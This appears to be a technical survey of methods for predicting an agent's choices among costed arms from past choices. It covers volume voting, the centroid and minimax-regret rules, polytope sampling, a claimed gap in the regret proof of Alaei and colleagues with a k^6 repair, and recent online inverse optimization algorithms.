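### One set, five predictions

We can use the two-arm triangle again to calculate how much more arm 1 must cost than arm 2 before each rule stops predicting arm 1. The observer knows only that v_1 − v_2 is at least 0.2, and all the vectors in the triangle count equally. The figures here are original calculations, not results from any of the papers.

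Only the difference d = v_1 − v_2 matters, and it lies between 0.2 and 1. Arm 1 is best if d is at least the cost gap g. The value vectors that satisfy this form a smaller triangle with area (1 − g)²/2 inside the full triangle, which has area 0.32.

- **Volume vote.** Arm 1's share is (1 − g)²/0.64. It falls to one half at g = 0.434.
- **Centroid rule.** The centroid is the average of the three corners (0.2, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 0.8), which is (0.733, 0.267). The difference is 0.467, so the rule switches there.
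- **Minimax-regret rule.** Predicting arm 1 loses at most g − 0.2, which happens if d is 0.2. Predicting arm 2 loses at most 1 − g, which happens if d is 1. The two are equal at g = 0.6.

With two arms, the rules use the median, the mean and the midpoint of the possible differences. They disagree because the triangle is wide where the difference is small and narrows to a point where it is 1. The narrow end has little area, so it has little effect on the median. It raises the mean somewhat more. The midpoint depends only on the smallest and largest possible differences, so the triangle's width doesn't affect it.

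At a gap of 0.45, the volume vote predicts arm 2, while the centroid and minimax-regret rules still predict arm 1. At 0.5, the centroid rule also predicts arm 2, and only the minimax-regret rule still predicts arm 1. The next table shows the risk of each prediction.

| Cost gap | Prediction | Share of the set where it is right | Average loss | Worst loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | Arm 1 | 47% | 0.070 | 0.25 |
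| 0.45 | Arm 2 | 53% | 0.087 | 0.55 |
| 0.50 | Arm 1 | 39% | 0.098 | 0.30 |
| 0.50 | Arm 2 | 61% | 0.065 | 0.50 |

At 0.45, arm 2 is right slightly more often, but when it's wrong the loss tends to be larger, so arm 1 has the lower average loss. At 0.5, arm 2 is right more often and has the lower average loss, though its worst-case loss is still larger.

A random draw predicts arm 1 with probability 47% at the smaller gap and 39% at the larger one. It has no fixed switching point. A predictor that uses a single consistent vector does have one, which could be anywhere from 0.2 to 1. Some common methods for linear programs return a corner of the set. The corners of this triangle have differences of 0.2, 0.2 and 1, so a vector chosen this way would always put the switching point at either 0.2 or 1.

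This can lead to a large total loss. Suppose the true difference is 1, the observer always uses the smallest consistent difference, and the cost gap starts at 0.21 and rises by 0.01 per round. Each round, the observer predicts arm 2, the agent plays arm 1, and the smallest consistent difference rises by only 0.01. Over 79 rounds the total loss is 31.6. With rising costs, the volume vote loses the most here when the cost gap is just above its switching point every round. Each wrong prediction then removes half of the remaining area, and the losses are 0.57, 0.40, 0.28 and so on, which add up to less than 2.

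### When the winner holds barely a tenth of the set

With k arms, the winner of the vote has at least 1/k of the volume (half, when there are two arms), because k shares that add up to 1 can't all be smaller than 1/k. If ten arms have equal costs and there is no record of past actions, each has 10% of the volume by symmetry. Lowering one arm's cost very slightly makes it the winner with just over 10%, even though a different arm is the best choice in almost 90% of the set.

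That seems harmless when the arms are all equally unknown. It is worse when some of the arms are nearly identical, because they split the volume between them. Suppose arm 1 has always been too expensive to play, and the record shows that arms 2 to 10 are worth almost exactly the same amount, though not how much. Now arm 1 becomes affordable, at 0.55 more than the others, which all have the same price. Arm 1 is best in 0.45²/2, or 10.1%, of the set. The other nine share the remaining 89.9%, which gives each of them just under 10%. The volume vote therefore predicts arm 1, although any one of the nine would be the better choice than arm 1 under about 90% of the vectors. The average loss from predicting arm 1 is about 0.57, against 0.02 for any of the others. The centroid rule and the minimax-regret rule both avoid arm 1. (These figures are original calculations too.)

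Advertising can easily produce arms like these. If each possible bid is an arm, neighbouring bids win nearly the same clicks at nearly the same price, and a finer grid of bids divides their volume among more arms.

*Multiscale Reward Hedging from Correct Demonstrations* (Dewasurendra, 2026) avoids the problem with a vote in which a hypothesis can support several actions at once. The method covers the possible reward functions with a finite list of hypotheses at each of several levels of precision. A hypothesis supports every action that it rates within a set tolerance of the best, and the learner recommends the action with the most weighted support. After seeing the expert's choice, the learner discards every hypothesis that didn't support it and doubles the weight of those that supported it but not the recommendation. The recommendation had at least as much support as the expert's choice,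 so the doubling never adds more weight than the discarding removes. In the example above, if the tolerance is wider than the differences between the nine similar arms, each of those arms would get support from nearly the same 90% of the hypotheses.

The example also shows the difference between what Gupta and colleagues call proper and improper predictors. A proper predictor uses one estimate of the hidden values, fixed before the options are known, and recommends the best option under that estimate. The centroid rule is proper because it computes its estimate from the record alone, but the volume vote is improper. If the prices of arms 3 to 10 rise out of reach, the vote's prediction switches from arm 1 to arm 2, although the prices of those two arms haven't changed and the agent has made no new choice. No single value vector could produce this switch, because removing other options never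 changes the order of two arms under a fixed value vector. The centroid gives an observer an explicit account of what the agent values, but the observer can't always infer one from the vote's predictions.

### Exact volumes are too hard to compute

According to Alaei and colleagues, one prediction takes as much computation as finding the volumes of polynomially many k-dimensional polytopes, one for the set and one for each arm's region. This is manageable with very few arms. *Some Algorithmic Problems in Polytope Theory* gives a method that takes polynomial time if the number of dimensions is fixed. The method finds the polytope's corners, cuts the polytope into simplices (triangles, tetrahedra and their higher-dimensional equivalents) and adds up their volumes.

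Computing the exact volume becomes intractable with many arms. Dyer and Frieze proved in 1988 that this problem is #P-hard for polytopes, so a fast method could also be used to quickly count the solutions of any problem whose solutions are easy to check. Almost nobody thinks that is possible. According to *Deterministic Volume Estimation of Truncated Hypercubes* (Gunluk, 2026), their result holds even for a unit cube with a single flat cut.

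Computing the volume is hard even for polytopes that an agent's choices can produce. Suppose the agent never errs and each time chooses between two equally priced arms, with all the others unavailable. Each choice shows only that one arm is worth at least as much as another, so the record is a partial ranking. The volume of the consistent set is the share of all possible full rankings that agree with this record. If the agent chose arm 1 over arm 2 and over arm 3, two of the six rankings of three arms remain, and the volume is one third. Counting the full rankings that agree with a general partial ranking is #P-hard.

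An approximate volume would be enough, but it is also hard to compute without randomness. Gunluk cites results from the 1980s showing that a deterministic algorithm needs exponential time to estimate the volume of a convex body, even roughly, if it can only test whether given points are inside. Her own deterministic method avoids this for cubes with a fixed number of cuts of a special type, in which raising any coordinate can only bring a point closer to the cut. The method doesn't cover consistent sets, because their cuts compare one value with another, so raising a coordinate can move a point toward a cut or away from it. The number of cuts also isn't fixed, since every round adds more.

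### Testing a vector and sampling the set

Random sampling makes the problem tractable because the observer can draw vectors uniformly from CV(t) and count how often each arm is best, without computing any volumes.

To pick an arm, the predictor must be able to test whether a value vector v is in the set. It does this by replaying the record under v, as described earlier, which doesn't require a search over the slack numbers. Finding the best of the k arms takes about k operations per past round, or about tk for a record of t rounds. With ten arms and 1,000 rounds, one test takes about 10,000 operations.

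Sampling vectors and slack numbers together would give the wrong answer, because it favours vectors that allow a wider range of slack. With a single past round and a budget of 0.25, a vector that implies a regret of 0.05 allows any slack from 0.05 to 0.25, while one that implies a regret of 0.20 allows only 0.20 to 0.25. A uniform sample of pairs would be four times as dense near the first vector as near the second, but the volume vote weights them equally.

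The observer can draw the sample with a random walk called hit-and-run. At each step, the observer picks a random direction from the current point in the set, finds where the line through that point leaves the set on both sides, and moves to a random point on the segment between. The set is convex, so the observer can find each end by repeatedly halving an interval and testing the midpoint. After enough steps, the position is almost uniformly distributed over the set and almost independent of the starting point.

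Zhang (2026), in *Hit-and-Run Mixes as Fast as the Ball Walk*, gives the current best bound on how many steps are enough. In n dimensions, it is of the order of n² × √(log n) × log³(M/ε). The permitted error, ε, is the largest difference, over all regions, between the probability the walk gives to a region and that region's true share. The walk must have what Zhang calls a warm start, in which no region is more than M times as likely as it should be. An earlier bound by Chen and Eldan also had n², but grew with the eleventh power of M/ε. For M = 10 and ε = 0.01, (M/ε)¹¹ is 10³³, whereas log³(M/ε) is about 330.

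The bound requires the set to be roughly equally wide in all directions, and consistent sets usually aren't. Choices reveal differences between values much better than their overall level, so after a while the set looks like a long rod. If the record fixes the differences to within 0.01 and leaves the level open, the rod is about a hundred times as long as it is wide, and a random direction nearly always gives a very short jump. The observer can fix this by stretching the narrow directions before starting the walk. A linear stretch multiplies all volumes by the same factor, so every arm keeps its share of the total. Finding the right stretch from scratch takes the most computation. The best method Zhang cites, which also estimates the volume, needs on the order of n^3.5 membership tests plus n³/ε², leaving out logarithmic factors.

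*Faster logconcave sampling from a cold start in high dimension* (2025) describes another sampler, a random walk called In-and-Out, which needs no line search. The walk takes a small random step that may leave the set, then draws points around the new position until one is inside. If this takes too many attempts, the algorithm stops and reports failure. *Zeroth-order Logconcave Sampling* (2025) changes the algorithm to restart instead. Both versions only need to test whether a point is in the set, which suits this problem because the observer can test a value vector by replaying the agent's record.

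### An approximate vote is enough

A sample gives only estimates of the shares, so the arm with the largest share in the sample may not have the largest share in the full set. This does little harm. A wrong prediction is informative because the predicted arm was best under a reasonable share of the set, and it is almost as informative when that share is nearly 1/k of the volume as when it is the full 1/k.

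Suppose the observer wants an arm that holds at least (1 − ε)/k of the volume, where ε is now the permitted shortfall. Estimating every arm's share to within ε/(2k) is enough. The arm with the largest true share holds at least 1/k, so its estimate is at least 1/k − ε/(2k). The arm with the largest estimate has an estimate at least that high, and its true share is at most ε/(2k) below its estimate, so it holds at least (1 − ε)/k.

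Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on sampling error, shows how many vectors this takes. If the vectors are independent and exactly uniform, the chance that one arm's estimate is off by more than ε/(2k) after N draws is at most 2·exp(−Nε²/(2k²)). Adding this up over k arms and setting the result equal to an acceptable failure probability p gives

N = 2k² ln(2k/p) / ε².

For ten arms, ε = 1/2 and a failure probability of p = 0.01, the observer needs about 6,100 vectors to pick an arm with at least 5% of the volume. The failure probability applies to each round separately. To keep the total risk over 1,000 rounds at 1%, the observer needs p = 0.00001, which raises the number of vectors only to about 11,600.

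Hoeffding's inequality overestimates the number of vectors needed when shares are small, because it allows for as much sampling noise as a share of one half would have. Inequalities that account for the size of the share reduce the requirement to 8k ln(k/p)/ε², or about 2,200 vectors in the same example. This number grows with k rather than k², so fifty arms require about 13,600 vectors instead of 184,000.

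The vectors from a random walk are only nearly uniformly distributed. If the walk's error is a small fraction of 1/k, it shifts the estimated shares by no more than that amount. By Zhang's bound, this extra precision takes few additional steps because the number of steps depends on the logarithm of the error.

For ten arms after 1,000 rounds, drawing 6,100 vectors with 100 steps (n²) per vector and 40 membership tests per step takes roughly 240 billion operations, which an ordinary processor can do in a few minutes. This estimate leaves out the constants and logarithms in the bound on the number of steps, so a sample with a proven guarantee would take longer.

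But the observer can reuse vectors from one round to the next. The consistent set only shrinks, so if vectors are drawn uniformly from CV(t), those that pass the next round's test are a uniform sample of CV(t + 1). If the observer stores each vector's running total of regret, updating 6,100 vectors takes about 61,000 operations. If a choice leaves only a tenth of the volume, about 610 vectors remain, and the observer can start new walks from them to replace the rest. The remaining vectors also show which directions are narrow and need stretching.

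When all the arms depend on one unknown, such as the value of a click, the observer can skip the sampling because the consistent values form an interval. Each bid's share is the length of the part of the interval where that bid is best. Dewasurendra's vote also takes less computation in this case. In general, his list of hypotheses grows exponentially with the number of unknowns, but if the possible reward functions lie along a smooth one-dimensional curve, he can compute the vote exactly in polynomial time.

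## How large the prediction error can be

Alaei and colleagues prove that if the agent keeps within its regret budget f(T), the total prediction regret of the volume vote over the first T rounds is at most of the order of

k⁴ × (f(T) + 1) × log T,

where k is the number of arms. "Of the order of" leaves out a constant factor, which works out at about 128 in their proof.

The bound grows slowly with the number of rounds, at least directly. Going from a thousand rounds to a million only doubles the logarithm. The budget matters more. If f(T) grows like √T, the prediction regret per round goes to zero as the record gets longer. If the agent instead loses a fixed 0.02 in every round, f(T) is 0.02T and the bound grows faster than T. It is then useless, because the predictor can't lose more than 2 in a round anyway. (The predicted arm is best under some consistent vector, so it costs at most 1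 more than the truly best arm, and it is worth at most 1 less.)

The proof has a gap, which we describe after going through its steps. An elementary argument fills the gap but replaces k⁴ with k⁶.

### From prediction regret to pairs of arms

The first step is to split the prediction regret in each round into the agent's own regret and an excess loss. The agent's own regret is the difference in value between the best arm and the arm it played. The excess loss is the difference in value between the played arm and the predicted one. In the first section's example, where the advertiser bought the top position and the observer predicted the bottom one, the prediction regret of 0.15 is her own regret of 0.10 plus an excess loss of 0.05.

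The agent's own regret adds up to at most f(T) over all rounds, so only the excess losses still need a bound. The excess loss is zero whenever the prediction matches the choice. Alaei and colleagues group the remaining rounds by which arm the agent played and which arm the predictor named, which gives k(k − 1) ordered pairs, or six for three arms. They bound the excess loss for each pair and multiply by the number of pairs.

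Treating the pairs separately wastes information, since we can often learn about a third arm from a choice between two others. But it reduces the problem to one number per pair, the difference in value between the two arms.

### Why a wrong prediction is informative

Suppose the predicted arm is p and the agent plays arm a. Let L and U be the smallest and largest values of v_a − v_p over the consistent set, and let c be the cost gap, c_a − c_p. If v_a − v_p is greater than c, arm a is better than arm p. So for every vector in the consistent set under which p is best, v_a − v_p lies between L and c.

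This region can't be tiny, because p won the vote and so holds at least 1/k of the volume. The cost gap must therefore be above L, and Alaei and colleagues' key lemma is that it lies at least 1/(8k) of the way from L to U.

In the example of the advertiser with three ad positions, suppose the observer knows that the top position is worth between 0.10 and 0.40 more to her than the middle one. If the vote predicts the middle and she buys the top, then by the lemma the top cost at least 0.10 + 0.30/24 = 0.1125 more than the middle. If she never errs, the top is worth at least that much more to her, so the lower end of the range rises from 0.10 to at least 0.1125.

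The lemma is what makes the volume vote work. A predictor that uses an arbitrary consistent vector has no such guarantee.

To prove the lemma, Alaei and colleagues slice the consistent set into layers, one for each possible value z of the difference v_a − v_p. Let g(z) be the size of the layer at z, scaled so that the total is 1. They claim that g is concave, meaning that its graph never sags below a straight line between two of its points. If so, g can't be more than twice as high anywhere below the cut at c as it is at the cut itself, provided the cut is in the lower half of the range. Above the cut, g can't fall faster than a straight line that reaches zero at U. This gives two estimates:

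- The part below the cut holds at most 2g(c)(c − L) of the volume.
- The part above it holds at least g(c)(U − c)/2.

If the cut were less than 1/(8k) of the way up, the first quantity would be less than 1/k of the second. The other k − 1 arms together hold at least the second quantity, so one of them would have a larger share than p, which contradicts p having won the vote.

### How the regret budget slows the learning

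When the agent can make mistakes, a wrong prediction might not raise the lower end L. Repeated wrong predictions eventually do, because with each one a value vector near L uses up more of the budget.

Take one ordered pair, say the top position bought and the middle one predicted, and number the rounds in which it occurs 1, 2, 3 and so on. In the i-th such round, let the shortfall e_i be the true difference in value minus L. The excess loss in that round is at most e_i, and e_i never increases with i because the consistent set never grows. Let θ be the fraction of the range that the lemma guarantees, here 1/(8k).

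A vector at the bottom of the range just before the i-th occurrence is still in the set, so its regret over the whole record must be within the budget. At an earlier occurrence j, the cost gap was at most (1 − θ)e_j below the true difference, while this vector's difference is e_i below the true one. If e_i > (1 − θ)e_j, the agent's choice at j therefore counts as a mistake under this vector, with a regret of at least e_i − (1 − θ)e_j.

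If the shortfall hasn't changed between the two occurrences, this regret is θe_i. Suppose θ is 0.1 and the budget is 1. A shortfall of 0.5 then adds at least 0.05 to the vector's regret per occurrence, so it can last for at most about 20 occurrences. A shortfall of 0.05 can last for about 200. Reducing the shortfall tenfold takes ten times as many wrong predictions, so after i occurrences the shortfall is roughly proportional to 1/i. The slack after repeated choices at one price shrank at the same rate, but here the prices can change every time.

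Alaei and colleagues prove this by induction. They show that

e_i ≤ λ(f(T) + 1)/i,

where λ is a constant of about 2/θ². If the shortfall first exceeded this limit at occurrence i, the vector at the bottom of the range would already have gone over budget on the latest occurrences before it.

The square in 2/θ² comes from two effects. One factor of 1/θ arises because each occurrence uses up only a fraction θ of the shortfall. The other arises because only recent occurrences are sure to count. If the shortfall has fallen by more than a fraction θ since an earlier occurrence, the vector now at the bottom of the range might have no regret at that earlier occurrence. Evidence from one level of the shortfall is then of little use at the next, and the shortfall has to pass through about 1/θ levels before it falls substantially.

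With θ = 1/(8k), λ is about 128k².

### Where the logarithm comes from

A pair can occur at most T times, so its total excess loss is at most λ(f(T) + 1) times the harmonic sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... + 1/T. This sum is about ln T + 0.58, which is 7.5 for a thousand rounds and 14.4 for a million. There are fewer than k² pairs and λ is of order k², so the bound on the total loss over all pairs has a factor of order k⁴. Adding the agent's own regret, f(T), doesn't change the order of the bound.

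The bound contains a logarithm because small errors last longer than large ones. In the numerical example, the predictor could make an error of about 0.5 twenty times or 0.05 two hundred times, for a total of 10 either way. Each further level of precision can add as much total error as the one before, and a longer record leaves time for more levels. The bound needs the +1 because the first few wrong predictions can have large errors even if the agent's budget is zero.

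### A gap in the proof

The lemma depends on the claim that g, the size of the layers, is concave. In the preprint, Alaei and colleagues derive this from the fact that the consistent set is convex. For two arms the claim is correct. For three or more it is false in general. (The counterexample and the repair that follows are original analysis, not results from a published paper.)

Suppose an agent that never errs chooses among three arms. In the first round, arms 1 and 2 have the same cost, arm 3 is far too expensive, and the agent plays arm 1. In the second round, arms 2 and 3 have the same cost, arm 1 is far too expensive, and the agent plays arm 2. The consistent set now contains the vectors with v_1 ≥ v_2 ≥ v_3.

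We slice this set by the difference z = v_1 − v_2. For a fixed z, v_2 can be at most 1 − z, and v_3 ranges from 0 to v_2. Plotted with v_2 and v_3 as axes, each slice is a triangle with two sides of length 1 − z, so its area is (1 − z)²/2. That is 0.5 at z = 0, 0.125 at z = 0.5 and 0 at z = 1. The area is not a concave function of z, because a concave function that starts at 0.5 and ends at 0 would be at least 0.25 halfway. The area falls much faster than that because both sides shrink as z grows.

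With k arms in a known order, the layers shrink in k − 1 directions and g(z) = k(1 − z)^(k−1). This function is linear, and therefore concave, for k = 2, but it is strictly convex for every larger k.

In general, the Brunn–Minkowski theorem implies that, for the layers of a k-dimensional convex set, the (k − 1)th root of the layer's volume is concave, though the volume itself need not be. *An Elementary Introduction to Modern Convex Geometry* (Ball, 1997) devotes a lecture to the theorem. In the example, the root is a straight line, so an ordered list of arms is as extreme as the theorem allows.

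Much more of the volume can therefore lie near the lower end of the range than the lemma's proof assumes. With ten arms in a known order, the first 10% of the range of v_1 − v_2 holds 65% of the volume, whereas it could hold at most 19% if g were concave. A winning arm might therefore fit into a much thinner strip, and the choice that refutes it might raise the lower end by much less.

### A repair that gives k⁶

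A weaker version of the lemma follows from convexity directly, without any statement about layers. Choose a vector u in the consistent set at which v_a − v_p takes its largest value, U. Then shrink the whole set toward u, so that every point moves a fraction θ of the way to it. The shrunken copy has three properties:

1. It lies inside the original set, because each of its points is on a straight line between two points of that set.
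2. It has (1 − θ)^k times the volume, because every one of the k dimensions shrinks by the factor 1 − θ.
3. It contains no point in the first fraction θ of the range. Points that were at L have moved a fraction θ of the way toward U, and all the others are higher.

The first fraction θ of the range contains at most 1 − (1 − θ)^k of the volume, which is no more than kθ. The region of the vote's winner contains at least 1/k of the volume and lies entirely below the cut. If the cut is a fraction θ of the way up the range, kθ must be at least 1/k, so θ is at least 1/k².

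The next table compares the original lemma with this one. The right-hand column uses the exact formula, 1 − (1 − 1/k)^(1/k), which is slightly better than 1/k².

| Number of arms | Cut according to the original lemma, as a share of the range | Cut according to the repaired argument |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.3% | 29.3% |
| 3 | 4.2% | 12.6% |
| 8 | 1.56% | 1.66% |
| 9 | 1.39% | 1.30% |
| 20 | 0.63% | 0.26% |
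| 50 | 0.25% | 0.04% |

For up to eight arms, the repaired argument gives a deeper cut than Alaei and colleagues claimed, so their lemma is true in those cases even though their proof is invalid. With nine or more arms, the cut is shallower than they claimed. An advertising model in which every possible bid is an arm could easily have fifty arms, and the guaranteed cut would then be about six times smaller.

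The rest of the proof works with any θ. With θ = 1/k², the constant λ is of order k⁴ instead of k². Multiplying by the number of pairs gives a total prediction regret of order k⁶(f(T) + 1) log T.

The induction for the shortfall contains a smaller mistake. It requires an upper bound on the sum 1/m + 1/(m + 1) + ... + 1/(i − 1), where m is (1 − θ)i rounded down. The preprint uses ln(1/(1 − θ)), which is actually a lower bound. For example, the preprint's θ for two arms is 1/16, so at i = 16 the sum is the single term 1/15, or about 0.0667, while the logarithm is about 0.0645.

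Fixing this costs only a constant. For the first 4/θ occurrences of a pair, no induction is needed because a shortfall can't exceed 2 and the claimed limit is higher than that. After that, the sum is close enough to the logarithm that doubling λ, to 4/θ², makes up for the difference. The complete bound with both repairs is

f(T) + 4k⁵(k − 1)(f(T) + 1)(1 + 1/2 + ... + 1/T).

k⁴ could still be right. The counterexample refutes only one step of the proof, and the lemma could still hold for nine or more arms for some other reason. An ordered list of arms puts a lot of volume into a thin strip, but to refute the lemma, the strip would also have to contain the winner of a vote, and no other arm could hold more volume than the winner. Even a counterexample to the lemma wouldn't disprove the theorem, since the predictor would have to meet such sets repeatedly to lose that much.

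The paper appeared in the proceedings of a 2019 conference on web and internet economics, and its published text may differ from the preprint. The conference's dblp bibliography page, *15th WINE 2019*, lists the paper without a correction, and Google's research site still shows the abstract by Alaei and colleagues with the k⁴ bound. Until someone proves the lemma for larger numbers of arms, k⁶ is the safer bound to use for the volume vote.

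Both bounds are far too loose to predict the actual error. With three arms and a budget of √T, the repaired bound takes roughly 400 million rounds to drop below the trivial limit of 2 per round. It does show that the average error goes to zero for any agent whose average regret falls fast enough, whatever the costs are.

### When the agent never errs

For an agent with a budget of zero, the theorem still includes the factor log T, but the predictor's total loss actually has a limit that doesn't depend on the number of rounds. The same argument shows this, and the calculation is short. (It too is original.)

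Without slack, the lower end of the range rises to the cut immediately. Each wrong prediction for a pair therefore reduces that pair's shortfall by at least a fraction 1/k². The shortfall starts at no more than 2, because a difference between two values lies between −1 and 1. With three arms, the shortfall is at most 2 × (8/9)²⁰, or about 0.19, after twenty wrong predictions for the same pair, and about 0.02 after forty.

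The losses for a pair are then at most a geometric series, which adds up to 2k² however long it goes on. Over k(k − 1) pairs, the total prediction regret is at most

2k³(k − 1).

That is 16 for two arms, 108 for three and 18,000 for ten. If the original lemma held for ten arms, the same calculation would give 14,400, so the gap in the proof makes little difference at that size.

In the previous section's two-arm example, where costs rose to just above the vote's switching point every round, the losses were 0.57, 0.40, 0.28 and so on, each about 29% smaller than the last. That is the slowest decline possible under the repaired lemma for two arms, so the guaranteed rate is exact in this case. The losses still totaled less than 2, compared with the bound of 16. The bound is larger partly because it uses 1/k², or 25%, as the rate. It also starts with the widest possible shortfall and covers the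 worst case for both ordered pairs at once, while all the errors in the example were in one direction.

If the budget is even slightly above zero, the logarithm reappears in the proof, because vectors that imply only tiny regrets can stay in the set for many rounds.

### Counting wrong predictions

Alaei and colleagues' second theorem covers the case where the best arm beats all the others by at least a margin m in every round. It limits the number of rounds in which the prediction differs from the agent's choice to

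(k⁴(f(T) + 1) log T + f(T)) / m.

Each mismatch adds at least m to the regret of either the agent or the predictor, so the number of mismatches is at most the sum of their two regret bounds divided by m. The formula omits the constant factor in the regret bound, so it gives only the order of magnitude. With the repaired lemma, k⁴ becomes k⁶ here as well.

The logarithm isn't needed in this bound, although the published theorem includes it. When the agent plays the best arm and the predictor doesn't, the excess loss is at least m, so the shortfall for that pair must also be at least m. But the shortfall at the i-th occurrence is at most λ(f(T) + 1)/i. It falls below m once i exceeds λ(f(T) + 1)/m, and after that the pair can't produce another error of this kind. The repaired constants give a limit of

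4k⁵(k − 1)(f(T) + 1)/m + f(T)/m

on the number of mismatches. Take three arms, a margin of 0.05 and a budget that stays at 20. The total number of mismatches is then at most about 817,000, however many millions of rounds follow. That is still a very loose limit, but if we kept the logarithm, the limit at a million rounds would be over eleven million, which is more than the number of rounds.

For an agent that never errs, the number of wrong predictions is much smaller. The excess loss for a pair shrinks geometrically from at most 2, so it falls below the margin m after at most k² ln(2/m) wrong predictions. The total over all pairs is at most k³(k − 1) ln(2/m), which is about 200 with three arms and a margin of 0.05. Dividing the total regret bound of 108 by the margin would give 2,160, because that calculation counts every wrong prediction at the smallest excess loss the margin permits, although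 the early losses can be much larger.

The margin assumption is strong when prices can change freely. If one arm's price slowly rises from far below another's to far above it, the two arms will usually be almost equally good in some rounds. Prices would have to jump past that point to preserve the margin.

### What no predictor can avoid

Some loss is unavoidable even if the agent never makes a mistake, because the observer has no information about arms the agent has never had a reason to play. Alaei and colleagues use this to prove that no algorithm can guarantee total prediction regret below k/4.

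Suppose an even number of arms, k, is divided into pairs, with one arm in each pair worth 1 and the other worth 0. In the first round, arms 1 and 2 are free and all the others cost more than 1, so the others aren't worth playing. In the second round, only arms 3 and 4 are free, and so on for k/2 rounds. The agent always plays the good arm, but the observer learns nothing from this about the next pair. An observer who picks one of the two free arms at random is wrong half the time and loses 1 for each mistake, so the average total loss over k/2 rounds is k/4.

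The proof needs a small correction. It gives every even-numbered arm a value of 1 and every odd-numbered arm a value of 0, so a predictor that always names the even-numbered arm loses nothing. These values therefore don't prove the theorem for every algorithm.

If a coin flip decides which arm in each pair is the good one, any predictor has an even chance of being wrong in each round and an expected total loss of at least k/4. This expected loss is an average over all possible assignments of values, so at least one assignment must cause a loss that large, though which one may depend on the predictor.

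If a predictor breaks ties by a fixed rule, as the volume vote does, the lower limit doubles to k/2, because an opponent who knows the rule can make the predictor lose 1 in every round.

The agent's regret budget sets a second limit, which Alaei and colleagues don't discuss because their lower bound covers only an agent with no regret. Suppose two arms always cost the same and one is worth 0.1 more than the other, with a coin flip deciding which. An agent with a total budget of 20 alternates between them. It loses 0.1 every second round, so it can continue for 400 rounds. Its choices are the same whichever arm is better, so the observer learns nothing from them and loses 0.05 per round on average. After 400 rounds the expected prediction regret is 20, the same as the agent's budget. The same construction works for other fixed budgets, so an observer who sees only the agent's choices can't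 in general expect to have less regret than the agent.

With ten arms and an agent that never errs, the volume vote is guaranteed to lose at most 18,000, while no algorithm can guarantee a loss below 2.5. The upper bound grows with the fourth power of the number of arms, and the lower bound grows linearly. Alaei and colleagues called finding the best achievable bound the most natural open question, and later algorithms have brought the upper bound much closer to the lower one.

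## Predictors with smaller error, and some that keep no set

The better algorithms came from research on online inverse linear optimization, the general problem of which the route recommender and the medical resident in the first section are examples. In each round, the agent faces a new set of actions, each a list of d numbers, and takes the one with the highest weighted sum, where the d weights are hidden and never change. The learner recommends an action, then sees only the agent's choice.

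Choosing among arms with changing costs is a case of this problem. We write arm i as an action with k + 1 coordinates, with 1 in position i, 0 in the other arms' positions, and −c_i at the end. If the hidden weights are (v_1, ..., v_k, 1), the weighted sum is v_i − c_i, the agent's utility. For example, the top ad position at a price of 0.50 becomes (1, 0, 0, −0.50), and with the weights (0.80, 0.50, 0.30, 1) its sum is 0.30, as before. A learner for the general problem can therefore predict choices among arms, and its regret is the prediction regret. Until we have given the bounds, we assume that the agent never errs.

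### Every wrong prediction cuts through the estimate

Most of these algorithms are proper predictors, which recommend the best action under an explicit estimate of the hidden weights. For arms, the estimate is a list p of guessed values, and the algorithm predicts the arm with the highest p_i − c_i. Suppose it predicts arm b and the agent plays arm a.

- The agent prefers a, so v_a − v_b is at least the cost gap, c_a − c_b.
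- The estimate favours b, so p_a − p_b is at most the same cost gap.

The true difference between the two values is therefore at least as large as the estimated one. This places the true vector in a known half-space, the region on one side of a flat cut through the estimate. The cut also limits the loss, because the agent's gain from playing a instead of b, which is v_a − v_b minus the cost gap, is at most the amount by which the estimate understated the difference.

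Suppose the observer starts by guessing 0.50 for each of the three ad positions, and the prices are 0.50, 0.10 and 0.05. The prediction is the bottom position, because it is cheapest. The advertiser buys the middle one, so it must be worth at least as much to her as the bottom one. The true difference is 0.20, the estimated difference was zero, and the prediction lost 0.15. (The prices actually show that the middle is worth at least 0.05 more, but the algorithms below don't need the deeper cut.)

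This leaves a simple game, which Gollapudi and colleagues isolated in 2021. The learner names a point, and an opponent who sees it returns a half-space that contains the hidden vector and whose edge passes through the point. The learner's loss is the distance from the hidden vector to that edge. Any algorithm that limits the total loss in this game also limits the total regret of the recommendations, up to a small constant.

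### From √T to √d

To compare bounds, researchers usually scale the weights and the actions to length at most 1. On that scale, Bärmann and colleagues' original method, a form of gradient descent, has total regret of order √T. The circumcenter rule in *Contextual Inverse Optimization*, by Besbes, Fonseca and Lobel, reduced this to d⁴ log T. Gollapudi and colleagues reduced it to d log T with the centroid. Their second method, based on ellipsoids, has a bound that doesn't grow with T but is exponential in d log d.

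These set-based methods slow down because the description of the set grows every round. *Online Inverse Linear Optimization* (Sakaue, Tsuchiya and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the centroid method needs at least on the order of d⁵T³ operations per round, which is more than 10¹⁴ for 11 coordinates and 1,000 rounds. The paper matches the centroid method's d log T bound with the online Newton step, a gradient method that keeps only an estimate and a matrix. *Simple Projection-Free Algorithm for Contextual Recommendation with Logarithmic Regret and Robustness* (Sakaue, 2026) removes that method's slowest step, which forces the estimate back into its permitted range.

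Until August 2026, nobody knew whether a bound could be free of T and still polynomial in d for arbitrary sets of actions. Dewasurendra's multiscale vote, described earlier, then achieved a bound of order d, but it is very slow to compute. *Efficient Online Inverse Optimization with O(d) Regret* (Cai, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) achieved the same order with only about d² operations per round. Later in September, Sakaue reached √d with the randomized method described earlier, but with a constant of 2²¹, about two million, and no polynomial limit on its running time. In October, Gupta and colleagues reached √d without randomness, with a constant below 13 and a polynomial running time. The order √d is the best possible because an opponent can test one new coordinate per round, much as in the k/4 lower bound, which used pairs of new arms.

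| Algorithm | Date | Total regret, up to a constant | Extra work per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bärmann and colleagues, gradient descent | 2018 | √T | d |
| Besbes and colleagues, circumcenter | 2021 | d⁴ log T | polynomial in d and T |
| Gollapudi and colleagues, centroid | 2021 | d log T | polynomial in d and T |
| Gollapudi and colleagues, ellipsoid | 2021 | exponential in d log d | polynomial in d and T |
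| Sakaue and colleagues, online Newton step | 2025 | d log T | d², plus a projection |
| Sakaue, second-order perceptron | March 2026 | d log T | d² |
| Dewasurendra, multiscale vote | August 2026 | d | T to a power of order d |
| Cai and colleagues, variable metric | September 2026 | d | d² |
| Sakaue, matrix weights | September 2026 | √d, on average | dT to a power of order d |
| Gupta and colleagues, revocable metric | October 2026 | √d | d² log T, on average |

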